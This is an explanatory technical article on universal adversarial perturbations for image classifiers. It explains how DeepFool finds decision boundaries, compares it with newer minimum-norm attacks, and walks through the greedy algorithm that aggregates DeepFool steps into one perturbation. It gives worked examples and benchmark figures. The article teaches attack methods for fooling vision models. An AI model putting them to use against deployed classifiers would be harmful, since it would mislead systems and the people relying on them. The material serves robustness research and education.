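# Universal adversarial perturbations and whether boundary-search attacks such as DeepFool can be extended to produce them

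## What is a universal adversarial perturbation?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small change that makes a classifier mislabel most of the inputs it is added to. In the best-known examples, the inputs are images and the change is a faint pattern the same size as the image. An attacker adds the same pattern to pictures of a dog, a bus and a teapot, and an image-recognition network changes its label for each one, while a person sees almost no difference. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) first showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that such patterns exist for deep neural networks.

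The discovery of universal adversarial perturbations extended an older result. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers had shown by 2004 how to get messages past simple spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found a general way to fool neural networks with tiny changes to their inputs. Each change was made for a single input, and few people expected one change to work on nearly every input.

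### Classifiers, boundaries and distances

A classifier takes an input x and returns a label. If x is an image, it is a long list of numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels, usually between 0 and 255. Many networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, take images of 224 by 224 pixels. That makes d = 150,528 numbers, so each image is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The network computes one score per class, f₁(x) to f_c(x), and the label is the class with the highest score:

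k(x) = arg max_j f_j(x)

Images that lie close together mostly get the same label, so the classifier divides the space into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the set of points where two regions meet and their classes tie for the highest score. Changing an image's label means moving the image across that boundary, and the shortest path to it is perpendicular, along the boundary normal.

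A per-input perturbation r(x) is a change computed for one particular x that carries it across. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, took the length of the shortest one as a measure of how robust the classifier is at x:

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a vector. Most work in the field uses one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single entry. A limit on the ℓ2 norm lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot if the rest stay nearly untouched, while a limit on the ℓ∞ norm lets the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly.

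### The definition

Let μ be the distribution from which inputs come, for instance natural photographs. A vector v is a universal adversarial perturbation for the classifier k if it meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖_p ≤ ξ
2. P_{x∼μ}( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The norm budget ξ is the largest size allowed for v, measured in either of the two norms above (p = 2 or p = ∞). The share of inputs on which the attacker will tolerate failure is δ, so with δ = 0.2, v has to change the label of at least 80% of inputs. Later papers, such as *BackWeak* (2025) and *CaptionFool* (2026), restate this definition almost unchanged.

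The attacker chooses a universal perturbation v before seeing the input x, whereas a per-input attacker chooses r after seeing x. Many different vectors can satisfy the definition for the same network, and v need not be the shortest of them. Whether a vector is universal depends on the classifier and the distribution of inputs, so one that changes a network's labels on holiday photos may have no effect on X-rays. Nobody can write down the distribution of natural photographs, so researchers compute v on a sample of images and then count the label changes on held-out images.

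For ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the perturbation to ξ = 10 in the ℓ∞ norm and ξ = 2000 in the ℓ2 norm. Each limit is about 4% of the average image's norm, which is about 250 in ℓ∞ and 50,000 in ℓ2. The two limits are not equivalent, because shifting all 150,528 numbers in an image by 10 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 3,900, nearly twice the ℓ2 limit. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2000, spread evenly, shifts each number by about 5. Even shifts of either size are hard to see in a photograph.

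A large vector is not necessarily universal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added random vectors of ℓ2 norm 2000 to images, and these changed the label that CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, assigned to only about 10% of them.

However, 4% is large by the standards of per-input attacks. The DeepFool paper reports average per-input perturbations of 0.27% of the image's ℓ2 norm for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet, both ImageNet networks, so the universal budget is roughly 15 to 20 times larger. Some increase is unavoidable, because Δ(x) is the length of the shortest perturbation that fools x, and v therefore can't be shorter than Δ(x) for any image it fools. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar comparison for the ℓ∞ norm. Universal attacks on ImageNet typically use a budget of 10, while per-input attacks with a budget of 2 often do considerable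 damage to an undefended network.

These settings are still in use. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) computes its vectors on 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, and tests them on the 50,000 validation images. Its budget of 10/255 is the same as the earlier budget of 10, rescaled for pixel values that run from 0 to 1. Results from different years are therefore easier to compare than is usual in machine learning, at least when the papers count success in the same way.

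### Changed labels and wrong labels

The second condition of the definition concerns the fooling rate, which is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds v. Accuracy is the share of inputs with the correct label. The fooling rate often differs from the drop in accuracy, because if the network already misclassified an image, v may change the label to a different wrong one or to the right one.

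Suppose a classifier gets six of ten images right, and adding v changes eight of the ten labels. Five of the six correct predictions become wrong. Of the four wrong predictions, two switch to another wrong class, one becomes correct and one stays the same. The fooling rate is 80%, and accuracy falls by 40 points, from 60% to 20%. Counting only the images the classifier originally got right, the same v has a success rate of five in six, or 83%.

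With real networks, the fooling rate can be much higher than the share of images that lose a correct label. The DeepFool paper reports that CaffeNet mislabels 42.6% of ImageNet validation images without any attack, so only 57.4% have a correct label to lose. The first universal perturbation for CaffeNet reached a fooling rate of 93.3%, so at least 35.9% of the validation images counted towards that rate even though CaffeNet already had them wrong.

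In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) distinguish three comparisons that can be confused. The prediction on the perturbed input can be compared with the classifier's prediction on the original input, with the original input's true label, or with the perturbed input's true label. The fooling rate uses the first comparison, and accuracy under attack, as researchers usually compute it, uses the second. All three agree if the classifier was right on the original input and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. The second condition seems safe to assume for faint patterns on photographs, but the first plainly fails for CaffeNet.

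Researchers use the fooling rate mostly because it is easy to compute. As Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, counting changed predictions requires no true labels, whereas measuring accuracy requires them. However, the count cannot show whether the new prediction is correct. The fooling rate also separates the effect of v from how good the classifier was beforehand, though there are other ways to do that. For example, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restricts its success rate to inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

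Papers use "fooling ratio" and "fooling rate" for different measures. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, use "fooling ratio" for the share of labels that change, and call it the most widely adopted measure for universal perturbations. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar image recognition, uses "fooling rate" only for correct predictions that turn wrong. Silva and colleagues list "fooling ratio" as another name for how often an attack reaches a class the attacker chose. Shafahi and colleagues report accuracy instead, and a fooling rate of 80% is not, in general, equivalent to an accuracy of 20%.

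### What universality changes for an attacker

To attack an image with a method such as DeepFool, the attacker needs that exact image and the model's gradients at it (the direction in which each score changes fastest), and has to run a new optimisation for every image. With a universal perturbation, the attacker runs the optimisation once, in advance, and then only has to add the result to each new image.

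This matters most when the attacker cannot know the input in advance or wait to see it. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) treats access to the input as the main difference between the two kinds of attack. Shafahi and colleagues mention attackers who cannot compute a perturbation on the go, and attackers who want to decide in the field which object to disguise. Malicious software sitting between a camera and a classifier could add v to every frame without ever running the model.

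An attack with v therefore has two stages, computing v and adding it to an input, which require different kinds of access. In the white-box setting, the attacker can read the model's weights and gradients; NIST's definition is broader and includes knowledge of the training data. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send it queries and see its outputs. NIST places "gray-box" cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Computing v by the original method requires white-box access to some model, but adding v to an input requires only the ability to tamper with that input.

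A perturbation transfers if it is computed on one model and also works against another. Transfer is separate from universality, which means working across many inputs, and neither property guarantees the other. For example, a universal perturbation may work on thousands of photographs but fail on a second network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal perturbations transferred to some extent and called them "doubly universal", a phrase that is still used and tends to blur the two properties. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, measure transfer separately by computing a perturbation v on a model f, adding it to the inputs of another model f′, and counting how often the label from f′ changes.

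An untargeted attack succeeds if the label changes at all. A targeted attack must move inputs to one chosen class t, so the condition becomes k(x + v) = t for most x. Weng and colleagues exclude images already in class t, which need no attack. With 1,000 classes, this is much harder to achieve with a single vector, but *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) trained a second network to produce targeted universal perturbations that moved an average of 52.0% of ImageNet validation images to the chosen class within the ℓ∞ budget of 10. DeepFool is untargeted because it moves an input toward whichever boundary is nearest.

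### Two kinds of attack

Whether DeepFool can be extended to universal perturbations depends on one more distinction. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, divides gradient-based attacks on single inputs into two families.

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. A fixed-budget attack instead sets a maximum size and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it, usually by raising the classifier's loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Cinà and colleagues list DeepFool in the first family. Their standard example of the second is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the loss and moves the result back within the budget whenever it exceeds the limit.

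The natural measure of a fixed-budget attack is its success rate at that budget. For a minimum-norm attack, it is the typical size of the perturbations, such as their median.

For a single image, the two problems are closely related. If the shortest perturbation that changes the label has length 1.5, a budget of 2 is enough but a budget of 1 is not. Fixed-budget attacks can also be used to estimate the length of the shortest perturbation. To compare the families fairly, Cinà and colleagues run each fixed-budget attack at a series of budgets, doubling the budget after a failure and halving it after a success, and then narrow in on the smallest budget that works.

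With one vector for many images that easy exchange breaks down. The definition of a universal perturbation fixes ξ and wants a high fooling rate, which is a fixed-budget task:

maximise P_{x∼μ}( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) subject to ‖v‖_p ≤ ξ

DeepFool computes a separate perturbation for each image, the smallest one that changes that image's label. Running it on ten thousand images gives ten thousand directions, but these don't determine which single direction would move most of the images across a boundary. A minimum-norm step also leaves no margin, because it stops as soon as the label changes, so a later step computed for another image could easily undo it. This gives reason to doubt that boundary-search attacks are suited to producing universal perturbations.

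### The short answer

The first universal attack used DeepFool as its inner step. It went through a set of images, computed the small extra push still needed to change the classifier's prediction for each one, and added these pushes into a single vector of limited size. In their survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) call the algorithm "Iterative Deep Fool".

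DeepFool can therefore be extended to produce universal perturbations. It is less clear why perturbations computed for particular images should add up to one that works on unseen images, or how often they cancel out instead. An attacker with a fixed budget might also do better by increasing the loss over many images at once instead of taking boundary steps. The first demonstrations used undefended image networks from 2016, so it remains open how well universal perturbations work against current models, models whose gradients the attacker cannot read, and models trained to resist them.

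## How does DeepFool find the nearest decision boundary?

DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near an image, moves the image to the boundary that this linear classifier would have, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. This works because a linear classifier's boundary is flat, and the shortest path to a flat boundary has an exact formula. Deep networks are not linear, but according to *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), researchers suspected early on that the networks' boundaries are roughly flat at close range.

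### A flat boundary

A linear classifier with two classes gives each input x a score, f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other, so the boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary.

The shortest path therefore runs along w, and the perturbation has the form r = cw for some number c. Adding cw to x changes the score by c‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 norm of w. To bring the score to zero, c has to equal −f(x)/‖w‖², which gives

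r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

This perturbation has length |f(x)|/‖w‖. No shorter one reaches the boundary, because a perturbation of length L can change the score by at most L‖w‖.

For example, let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, and ‖w‖² is 25. The formula gives r = −(20/25)(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4. The new point is (0.6, 0.8), and its score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0, so it lies on the boundary.

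The score alone does not determine the distance, because doubling w and b would double the score to 40 without moving the boundary. Dividing the score by ‖w‖, which also doubles, cancels this change.

### A curved boundary

If f is not linear, DeepFool puts the gradient ∇f(x) in place of w. The gradient changes from point to point, so a single step rarely lands on the boundary. The algorithm takes a step, recomputes the gradient and takes another:

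x_{i+1} = x_i − f(x_i) ∇f(x_i) / ‖∇f(x_i)‖²

It stops when the score changes sign, and the perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

Suppose the score is f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, whose boundary is an ellipse, and the starting point is (2, 2). The score there is 16 and the gradient is (4, 16), so the first step is −(16/272)(4, 16), or about (−0.24, −0.94). The score falls to 3.6 after this step, to 0.55 after the second and to 0.02 after the third. The fourth step ends at about (1.57, 0.62), practically on the ellipse.

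In this example the steps approach the boundary from one side and never cross it, so the label never changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw this in practice, so they multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the point over the boundary.

With only one variable, DeepFool's update becomes x − f(x)/f′(x), which is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that DeepFool for two classes is Newton's method with many variables. An image has thousands of pixel values, but f(x) = 0 is only one equation, so infinitely many steps would solve its linearised form. DeepFool takes the shortest, which was already known in numerical analysis as the normal flow method. DeepFool is fast because Newton's method converges very quickly near a solution. However, Newton's method isn't designed to find the zero nearest to the starting point, so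 DeepFool may not find the nearest point on the boundary.

### Many classes

A network with 1,000 classes has up to 999 boundaries to consider, one for each class that could overtake the current one. Let k̂ be the label of the original image. For every other class k, DeepFool computes the gap between the two scores and the difference between their gradients at the current point:

f′_k = f_k(x_i) − f_k̂(x_i)

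w′_k = ∇f_k(x_i) − ∇f_k̂(x_i)

If the scores were linear, the boundary with class k would lie at a distance of |f′_k|/‖w′_k‖. The linearised boundaries together enclose the current point in a polyhedron. DeepFool picks the class l with the smallest distance and steps to that face:

r_i = |f′_l| w′_l / ‖w′_l‖²

The nearest boundary often belongs to a class other than the one with the second-highest score. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog", with "wolf" 2 points behind and "sofa" 6 points behind. If the gap to "wolf" closes by 0.5 points per unit of distance and the gap to "sofa" by 3, the "wolf" boundary is 4 units away and the "sofa" boundary is only 2, so DeepFool steps towards "sofa". It repeats the comparison after every step, so its target class can change.

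The same method works for other norms. To find a small perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm, DeepFool divides the score gap by the sum of the absolute entries of w′ (its ℓ1 norm) and changes every pixel value by the result, up or down according to the sign of the corresponding entry in w′. In the linear example, each coordinate changes by 20/(3 + 4), or about 2.86, whereas the largest change in the earlier solution was 3.2. The Euclidean length, however, rises from 4 to about 4.04.

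### The results of 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with two existing attacks. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the training loss once and changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. A slower method by Szegedy and colleagues solves a series of optimisation problems that trade off the size of the perturbation against the classifier's error. The tests used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. The table gives the average perturbation size as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 norm, followed by the time needed for one image.

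| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20%, 110 ms | 100%, 20 ms | 25%, over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11%, 50 ms | 39%, 10 ms | 12%, over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3%, 1,100 ms | 12%, 180 ms | 2.4%, over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0%, 220 ms | 13%, 50 ms | 3.9%, over 7 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27%, 510 ms | 3.5%, 50 ms | not tested |
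| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19%, 800 ms | 4.7%, 80 ms | not tested |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. It found slightly smaller perturbations than the optimisation method and was at least 30 times faster. The fast gradient sign method was faster still, but its perturbations were 3.5 to 25 times larger than DeepFool's.

Part of that last gap comes from how the comparison was set up. The fast gradient sign method used one step size for all images, the smallest that fooled 90% of them, so images that were easy to fool received a much larger perturbation than they needed. The method also changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits the ℓ∞ norm better than the ℓ2 norm. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the MNIST and CIFAR-10 perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm, DeepFool's were only about two to three times smaller.

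They also trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs on perturbed images. Training on DeepFool's images made the MNIST networks about 50% more robust, measured by the average perturbation needed to fool them. Training on fast gradient sign images could make a network less robust, and it raised the Network in Network model's error on clean images from 11.5% to 21.2%. When they doubled or tripled the length of DeepFool's perturbations before training, the resulting network was less robust. They attributed this to the fact that an oversized perturbation can turn one digit into another, so the network learns from a wrongly labelled image.

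### Why the end point is not the nearest one

DeepFool is a greedy algorithm. Each step is the best one for the linear approximation at the current point, and it never goes back to correct an earlier step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation, though they believed its results were close.

In the ellipse example, DeepFool starts in a slightly wrong direction. It follows the gradient at (2, 2), which is perpendicular to the curve of equal score through that point, but that curve is not parallel to the ellipse at the point nearest to (2, 2). DeepFool therefore reaches the ellipse at (1.57, 0.62), a distance of 1.446 from the start, while the nearest point is (1.39, 0.72), at a distance of 1.419. The error is only 2% here, but it can be far larger in a deep network.

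*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) tests whether DeepFool's perturbations end exactly on the boundary and meet it at a right angle, as the shortest perturbation must.

To check whether DeepFool's perturbations end on the boundary, they shortened the perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded how many still fooled a ResNet-18 network. If the perturbations had ended on the boundary, even a slight shortening would have made them fail. Most still worked until they were cut to about 90% of their original length. DeepFool's deliberate 2% overshoot explains only a small part of this. The algorithm stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, which may lie well inside the neighbouring region.

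For the second property, they measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point, where a cosine of 1 means the two are parallel. The average was 0.89 (about 27 degrees) for LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 (about 82 degrees) for ResNet-18 and 0.21 (about 78 degrees) for WideResNet-28-10. On these larger networks, DeepFool's perturbations are closer to parallel with the boundary than to perpendicular. The vectors that the first universal attack adds up are therefore only rough substitutes for boundary normals.

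### Correcting the direction

SuperDeepFool adds a second kind of step to fix this. Once DeepFool has reached a misclassified point x₀ + r, the algorithm computes the gradient there and keeps only the part of r that lies along it:

r ← (r·∇f(x₀ + r)) ∇f(x₀ + r) / ‖∇f(x₀ + r)‖²

This projection turns the perturbation towards the boundary normal and shortens it. If the shortened perturbation no longer fools the classifier, the algorithm runs DeepFool again from the new point and projects again. On the ellipse, one round reduces the distance from 1.446 to 1.434 and a second reduces it to 1.425, close to the true minimum of 1.419.

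Both kinds of step are needed. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues proved that DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary if the gradient changes slowly enough and the starting point is close enough, but the proof doesn't establish the direction of the perturbation. They also proved that repeated projections converge either to a perturbation aligned with the gradient or to zero, which is useless.

They tried several ways of alternating the steps on CIFAR-10. The median perturbation length was 0.15 for plain DeepFool and 0.13 when one projection followed every DeepFool step. Three projections in a row gave 0.14, perhaps because repeated projection undid some of the progress towards the boundary. The median fell to 0.10 when DeepFool ran until it reached a misclassified point before each projection. They adopted this version, though they could only speculate about why it worked best.

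The improvement was larger on bigger networks. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the median perturbation length fell from 0.31 to 0.09, so DeepFool's perturbations were more than three times as long as necessary. The number of gradient computations per image rose from 23 to 37. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the median length fell from 1.36 to 0.80. The average cosine rose to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 on WideResNet-28-10, so the corrected perturbations were still about 40 degrees away from perpendicular to the boundary.

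### Bounding the error

Experiments can show that a perturbation is too long, by finding a shorter one, but they cannot show that it is the shortest. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Estimation Error*, proved a bound for a simpler procedure than DeepFool. They compute the gradient once, at the original image x, and follow that direction in a straight line until the score reaches zero. Let t be the distance travelled and d the true distance to the boundary. Since the line ends on the boundary, d cannot be greater than t. They proved that if x is close enough to the boundary, then

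t/ρ < d ≤ t

for any chosen ρ greater than √2 and at most 2. With ρ = 1.5, for instance, a straight-line distance of 0.3 means that the true distance is between 0.2 and 0.3. No perturbation shorter than 0.2 can then change the label, whatever attack produces it.

The proof combines two facts about smooth boundaries. When x is near the boundary, the gradient at x points in almost the same direction as the boundary's normal at the point nearest x. A small enough piece of the boundary also fits between two parallel hyperplanes that are close together. A line from x toward the boundary in nearly the normal direction therefore crosses both hyperplanes, and so the boundary, before it has gone much further than d.

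How close x has to be depends on the length of the gradient relative to the curvature of the score function. A linear classifier has no curvature, so the result holds at any distance. If the function is very irregular, or its gradient is nearly zero somewhere on the boundary, the result may hold only in an extremely thin band around the boundary. A network doesn't strictly satisfy the smoothness assumptions, but Brau and colleagues argue that a smooth function can stand in for it over the range of inputs that matters.

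Their bound does not apply to DeepFool's output, because DeepFool changes direction at every step and stops as soon as the label changes. They knew of no bound on DeepFool's error for an individual image.

### Where DeepFool ranks now

Newer minimum-norm attacks keep searching after they have fooled the classifier. DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm) takes gradient steps on a sphere around the image, shrinking the sphere after a success and enlarging it after a failure. FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) extends this idea to other norms. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) is closer to DeepFool because it also uses a linear approximation of the boundary, but its projections are more elaborate and are designed to keep the perturbation small throughout.

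In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues gave each attack an optimality score, which measures how close its perturbations come to the smallest that any tested attack found for the same images. An attack that always matched the best result would score 100%. Each attack could use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. The table shows the ℓ2 scores of one implementation of each attack on five CIFAR-10 networks.

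| Network | DDN | FMN | FAB | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0 | 97.5 | 96.9 | 67.2 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 85.2 | 86.1 | 57.6 |
| Adversarial training against unseen attacks | 97.9 | 93.7 | 97.4 | 27.1 |
| Gradient obfuscation | 83.2 | 81.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 96.6 | 96.4 | 95.6 | 50.0 |
| Average | 92.9 | 90.8 | 75.4 | 40.6 |

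DDN had the highest average of all the ℓ2 attacks, and DeepFool was among the five worst. In the ℓ∞ norm, DeepFool averaged 46.8% and the fast gradient sign method 62.9%, which reverses the 2015 result. One likely reason is that AttackBench searches for the smallest working budget, so the fast gradient sign method doesn't have to use the same step size for every image.

The fourth network in the table has a defence that makes its gradients a poor guide to where the boundary is. DeepFool and FAB fail on it almost completely, while DDN and FMN are affected much less, probably because the attacks choose their step length differently. DeepFool divides the score by the length of the gradient, so a misleading gradient gives a wrong distance as well as a wrong direction. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the top attacks rescale or project the gradient so that its size does not determine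 the step size.

SuperDeepFool is missing from AttackBench, so the evidence for it comes from its own authors. On the standard ImageNet ResNet-50, they report a median perturbation length of 0.09 for SuperDeepFool, 0.10 for FAB and FMN, and 0.17 for DDN. Yet Cinà and colleagues rank DDN first in the ℓ2 norm on ImageNet too. The rankings evidently depend on the networks and settings, and a lead of 0.01 over FAB and FMN is too small to settle which attack is best. Differences in networks and settings are much less likely to account for SuperDeepFool's improvement over DeepFool.

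Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) left DeepFool and FAB out of the seven minimum-norm attacks they considered in *Adversarial Frontiers*, though they included DDN and FMN. They searched for the combinations of these attacks that worked best on 17 defended networks. For the ℓ2 norm, the procedure selected ALMA, PDGD and a minimum-norm version of projected gradient descent. It didn't select DDN, but that doesn't necessarily mean DDN is weak, because the procedure favours attacks that succeed on images where the others do badly. FAB is still one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the standard test suite for robust models. On 12 of 13 further networks, the new ℓ2 combination came at least as close as AutoAttack to the smallest known perturbations. Scionis and colleagues stress that even the best of these results is only an upper limit on the true distance to the decision boundary.

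DeepFool's remaining advantage is that it needs little computation. On the undefended network in AttackBench, the original implementation used an average of 4 forward and 24 backward passes per image, compared with about 1,000 of each for DDN. An attack that has to process thousands of images, some of them repeatedly, may gain more from steps that are quick to compute than from the shortest possible steps, although some later universal attacks use DDN instead.

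## How did the original work turn DeepFool into a universal attack?

The first universal attack runs DeepFool on one image after another and adds each step to a running total, v. The procedure is greedy because at each image it takes the shortest step that changes that image's label, regardless of the step's effect on earlier images.

### The algorithm

The attacker needs a classifier k, a sample of images x₁ to x_m, a norm budget ξ and a target fooling rate 1 − δ. The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then runs as follows:

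1. Set v = 0.
2. Take the next image x_i. If k(x_i + v) already differs from k(x_i), leave v alone and go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, run DeepFool from x_i + v to find the shortest extra step that changes the label: Δv_i = arg min ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x_i + v + r) ≠ k(x_i).
4. Add the step and bring the result back within the budget: v ← P(v + Δv_i).
5. After the last image, count how many images in the sample v fools. Stop if the share is at least 1 − δ, and otherwise make another pass from step 2.

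DeepFool starts from x_i + v rather than x_i, so the extra step is short when v has already moved the image most of the way to a boundary and long when v has moved it away from the boundary.

The projection P replaces a vector that exceeds the budget with the nearest vector that doesn't. Under the ℓ2 norm, it shrinks the whole vector to length ξ. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it clips each entry to between −ξ and ξ, so with a budget of 10, (14, −3) becomes (10, −3). DeepFool's step is the shortest in the ℓ2 norm in both cases. With an ℓ∞ budget, the projection may cut off the part of the step that moved the image across the decision boundary.

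The perturbation v reaches the ℓ2 limit quickly, because on CaffeNet the limit is only about 15 times the length of an average DeepFool step. After that, whenever a new step would push v past the limit, the projection shrinks what earlier images contributed.

Each pass runs DeepFool at most once per image. DeepFool took about half a second per image on CaffeNet in 2015, so at that speed a pass over 10,000 images would take up to 85 minutes, and less once v fools many of them.

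The loop does not require DeepFool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose it for step 3 because it is efficient. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) uses the same loop but lets the user supply any untargeted per-input attack.

The algorithm stops at the first v it finds that is small enough and reaches the target, without looking for the smallest one. It isn't guaranteed to reach the target. Moosavi Dezfooli's doctoral thesis, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (2019), calls the algorithm "naive" and likens it to a stochastic method that updates its solution on one example at a time. Such methods can fluctuate a great deal and may never converge.

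### A worked example with two inputs

Suppose each input consists of only two numbers, so v = (v₁, v₂), and the boundaries are flat. The vector v fools input 1 if v₁ ≥ 1 and input 2 if −0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ ≥ 1. Each input is at a distance of 1 from its boundary. The table shows v over three passes, with no budget applied yet. The last column gives the distance from v to the point (1, 2).

| After the step for | v | v₁ | −0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ | Distance to (1, 2) |
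|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2.24 |
| Pass 1, input 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.6 | 2.00 |
| Pass 1, input 2 | (0.04, 1.28) | 0.04 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Pass 2, input 1 | (1, 1.28) | 1 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Pass 2, input 2 | (0.65, 1.74) | 0.65 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Pass 3, input 1 | (1, 1.74) | 1 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Pass 3, input 2 | (0.88, 1.91) | 0.88 | 1 | 0.16 |

In the first pass, the step for input 2 undoes nearly all of input 1's movement towards its boundary. The boundary normals, (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), point in partly opposite directions, so each unit moved towards input 2's boundary pushes input 1 back by 0.6. This setback shrinks with each pass, leaving input 1 short of its boundary by 0.96 after the first, 0.35 after the second and 0.12 after the third.

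The limit is (1, 2), which is also the shortest vector that fools the classifier on both inputs. Its length is 2.24, more than twice what either input needs alone. In general, if two inputs are each at distance 1 and the angle between their normals is θ, the shortest shared vector has length 1/cos(θ/2), which is 1.41 for perpendicular normals. If input 2's normal were (−0.96, 0.28), almost opposite to input 1's, the shared vector would be (1, 7), with a length of 7.07. If the normals are exactly opposite, no shared vector exists. This happens in a linear classifier with only two classes, where any v that pushes one class towards the boundary pushes the other away from it.

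The fooling rate stays at 50% despite the progress in the table, because at the end of every pass v fools input 2 and narrowly misses input 1. With a target of 100%, the algorithm would never stop, even though making v from the fourth pass 5% longer would fool both inputs.

With a budget of 2 in the ℓ2 norm, no allowed vector fools both inputs, because the shortest vector that does has a length of 2.24. The first two passes go as before, because v is still short enough. From the third pass on, each step reaches a boundary and the projection then pulls v back from it. Eventually v alternates between about (0.96, 1.75), after the step for input 1, and (0.83, 1.82), after the step for input 2. Neither vector fools either input, so the fooling rate has dropped from 50% to zero, although (1, 0) would fool input 1 with half the budget.

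A step that fools one input can also bring v closer to fooling another. If v fooled input 2 whenever 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ ≥ 1, the first pass would go from (1, 0) to (1.24, 0.32), which fools both inputs. This vector has length 1.28, while the shortest vector that fools both is (1, 0.5), with length 1.12. Taking the inputs in the opposite order gives (1, 0.8). The result therefore depends on the order of the inputs and need not be the smallest possible.

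### The method of successive projections

If the boundaries are flat, the vectors v that fool a given input form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat surface. DeepFool's step moves v to the nearest point of that half-space, which is an orthogonal projection. A vector that fools every input has to lie in all of the half-spaces. Greedy aggregation is then a much older algorithm, which looks for such a vector by projecting onto one half-space at a time.

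*Parallel Optimization* (Censor and Zenios, 1997) describes the standard way to find such a point, which is to project onto each set in turn and repeat the cycle. For half-spaces, this is the relaxation method of Agmon, Motzkin and Schoenberg, which dates from 1954. Like greedy aggregation, it skips any condition that the current point already meets. According to *A Sampling Kaczmarz-Motzkin Algorithm for Linear Feasibility* (2016), the perceptron, an early algorithm for training a simple neural network, belongs to the same family.

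The method converges to a point in all of the half-spaces if such a point exists, the method keeps returning to every half-space, and each step covers more than zero but less than twice the distance to the half-space. DeepFool multiplies its perturbation by 1.02, which is well inside that range.

The proof explains why it isn't fatal for one step to undo another. Let u be any vector that fools every input. Suppose v lies at a distance t from the half-space for the current input, and the step covers λt. Then

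‖v_new − u‖² ≤ ‖v − u‖² − λ(2 − λ)t²

Every step therefore brings v closer to u, even if it undoes the result for another input. The last column of the table shows this for u = (1, 2), where each step after the first cuts the distance by 40%. DeepFool's overshoot barely affects this guarantee, because λ(2 − λ) is 1 without overshoot (λ = 1) and 0.9996 with it (λ = 1.02).

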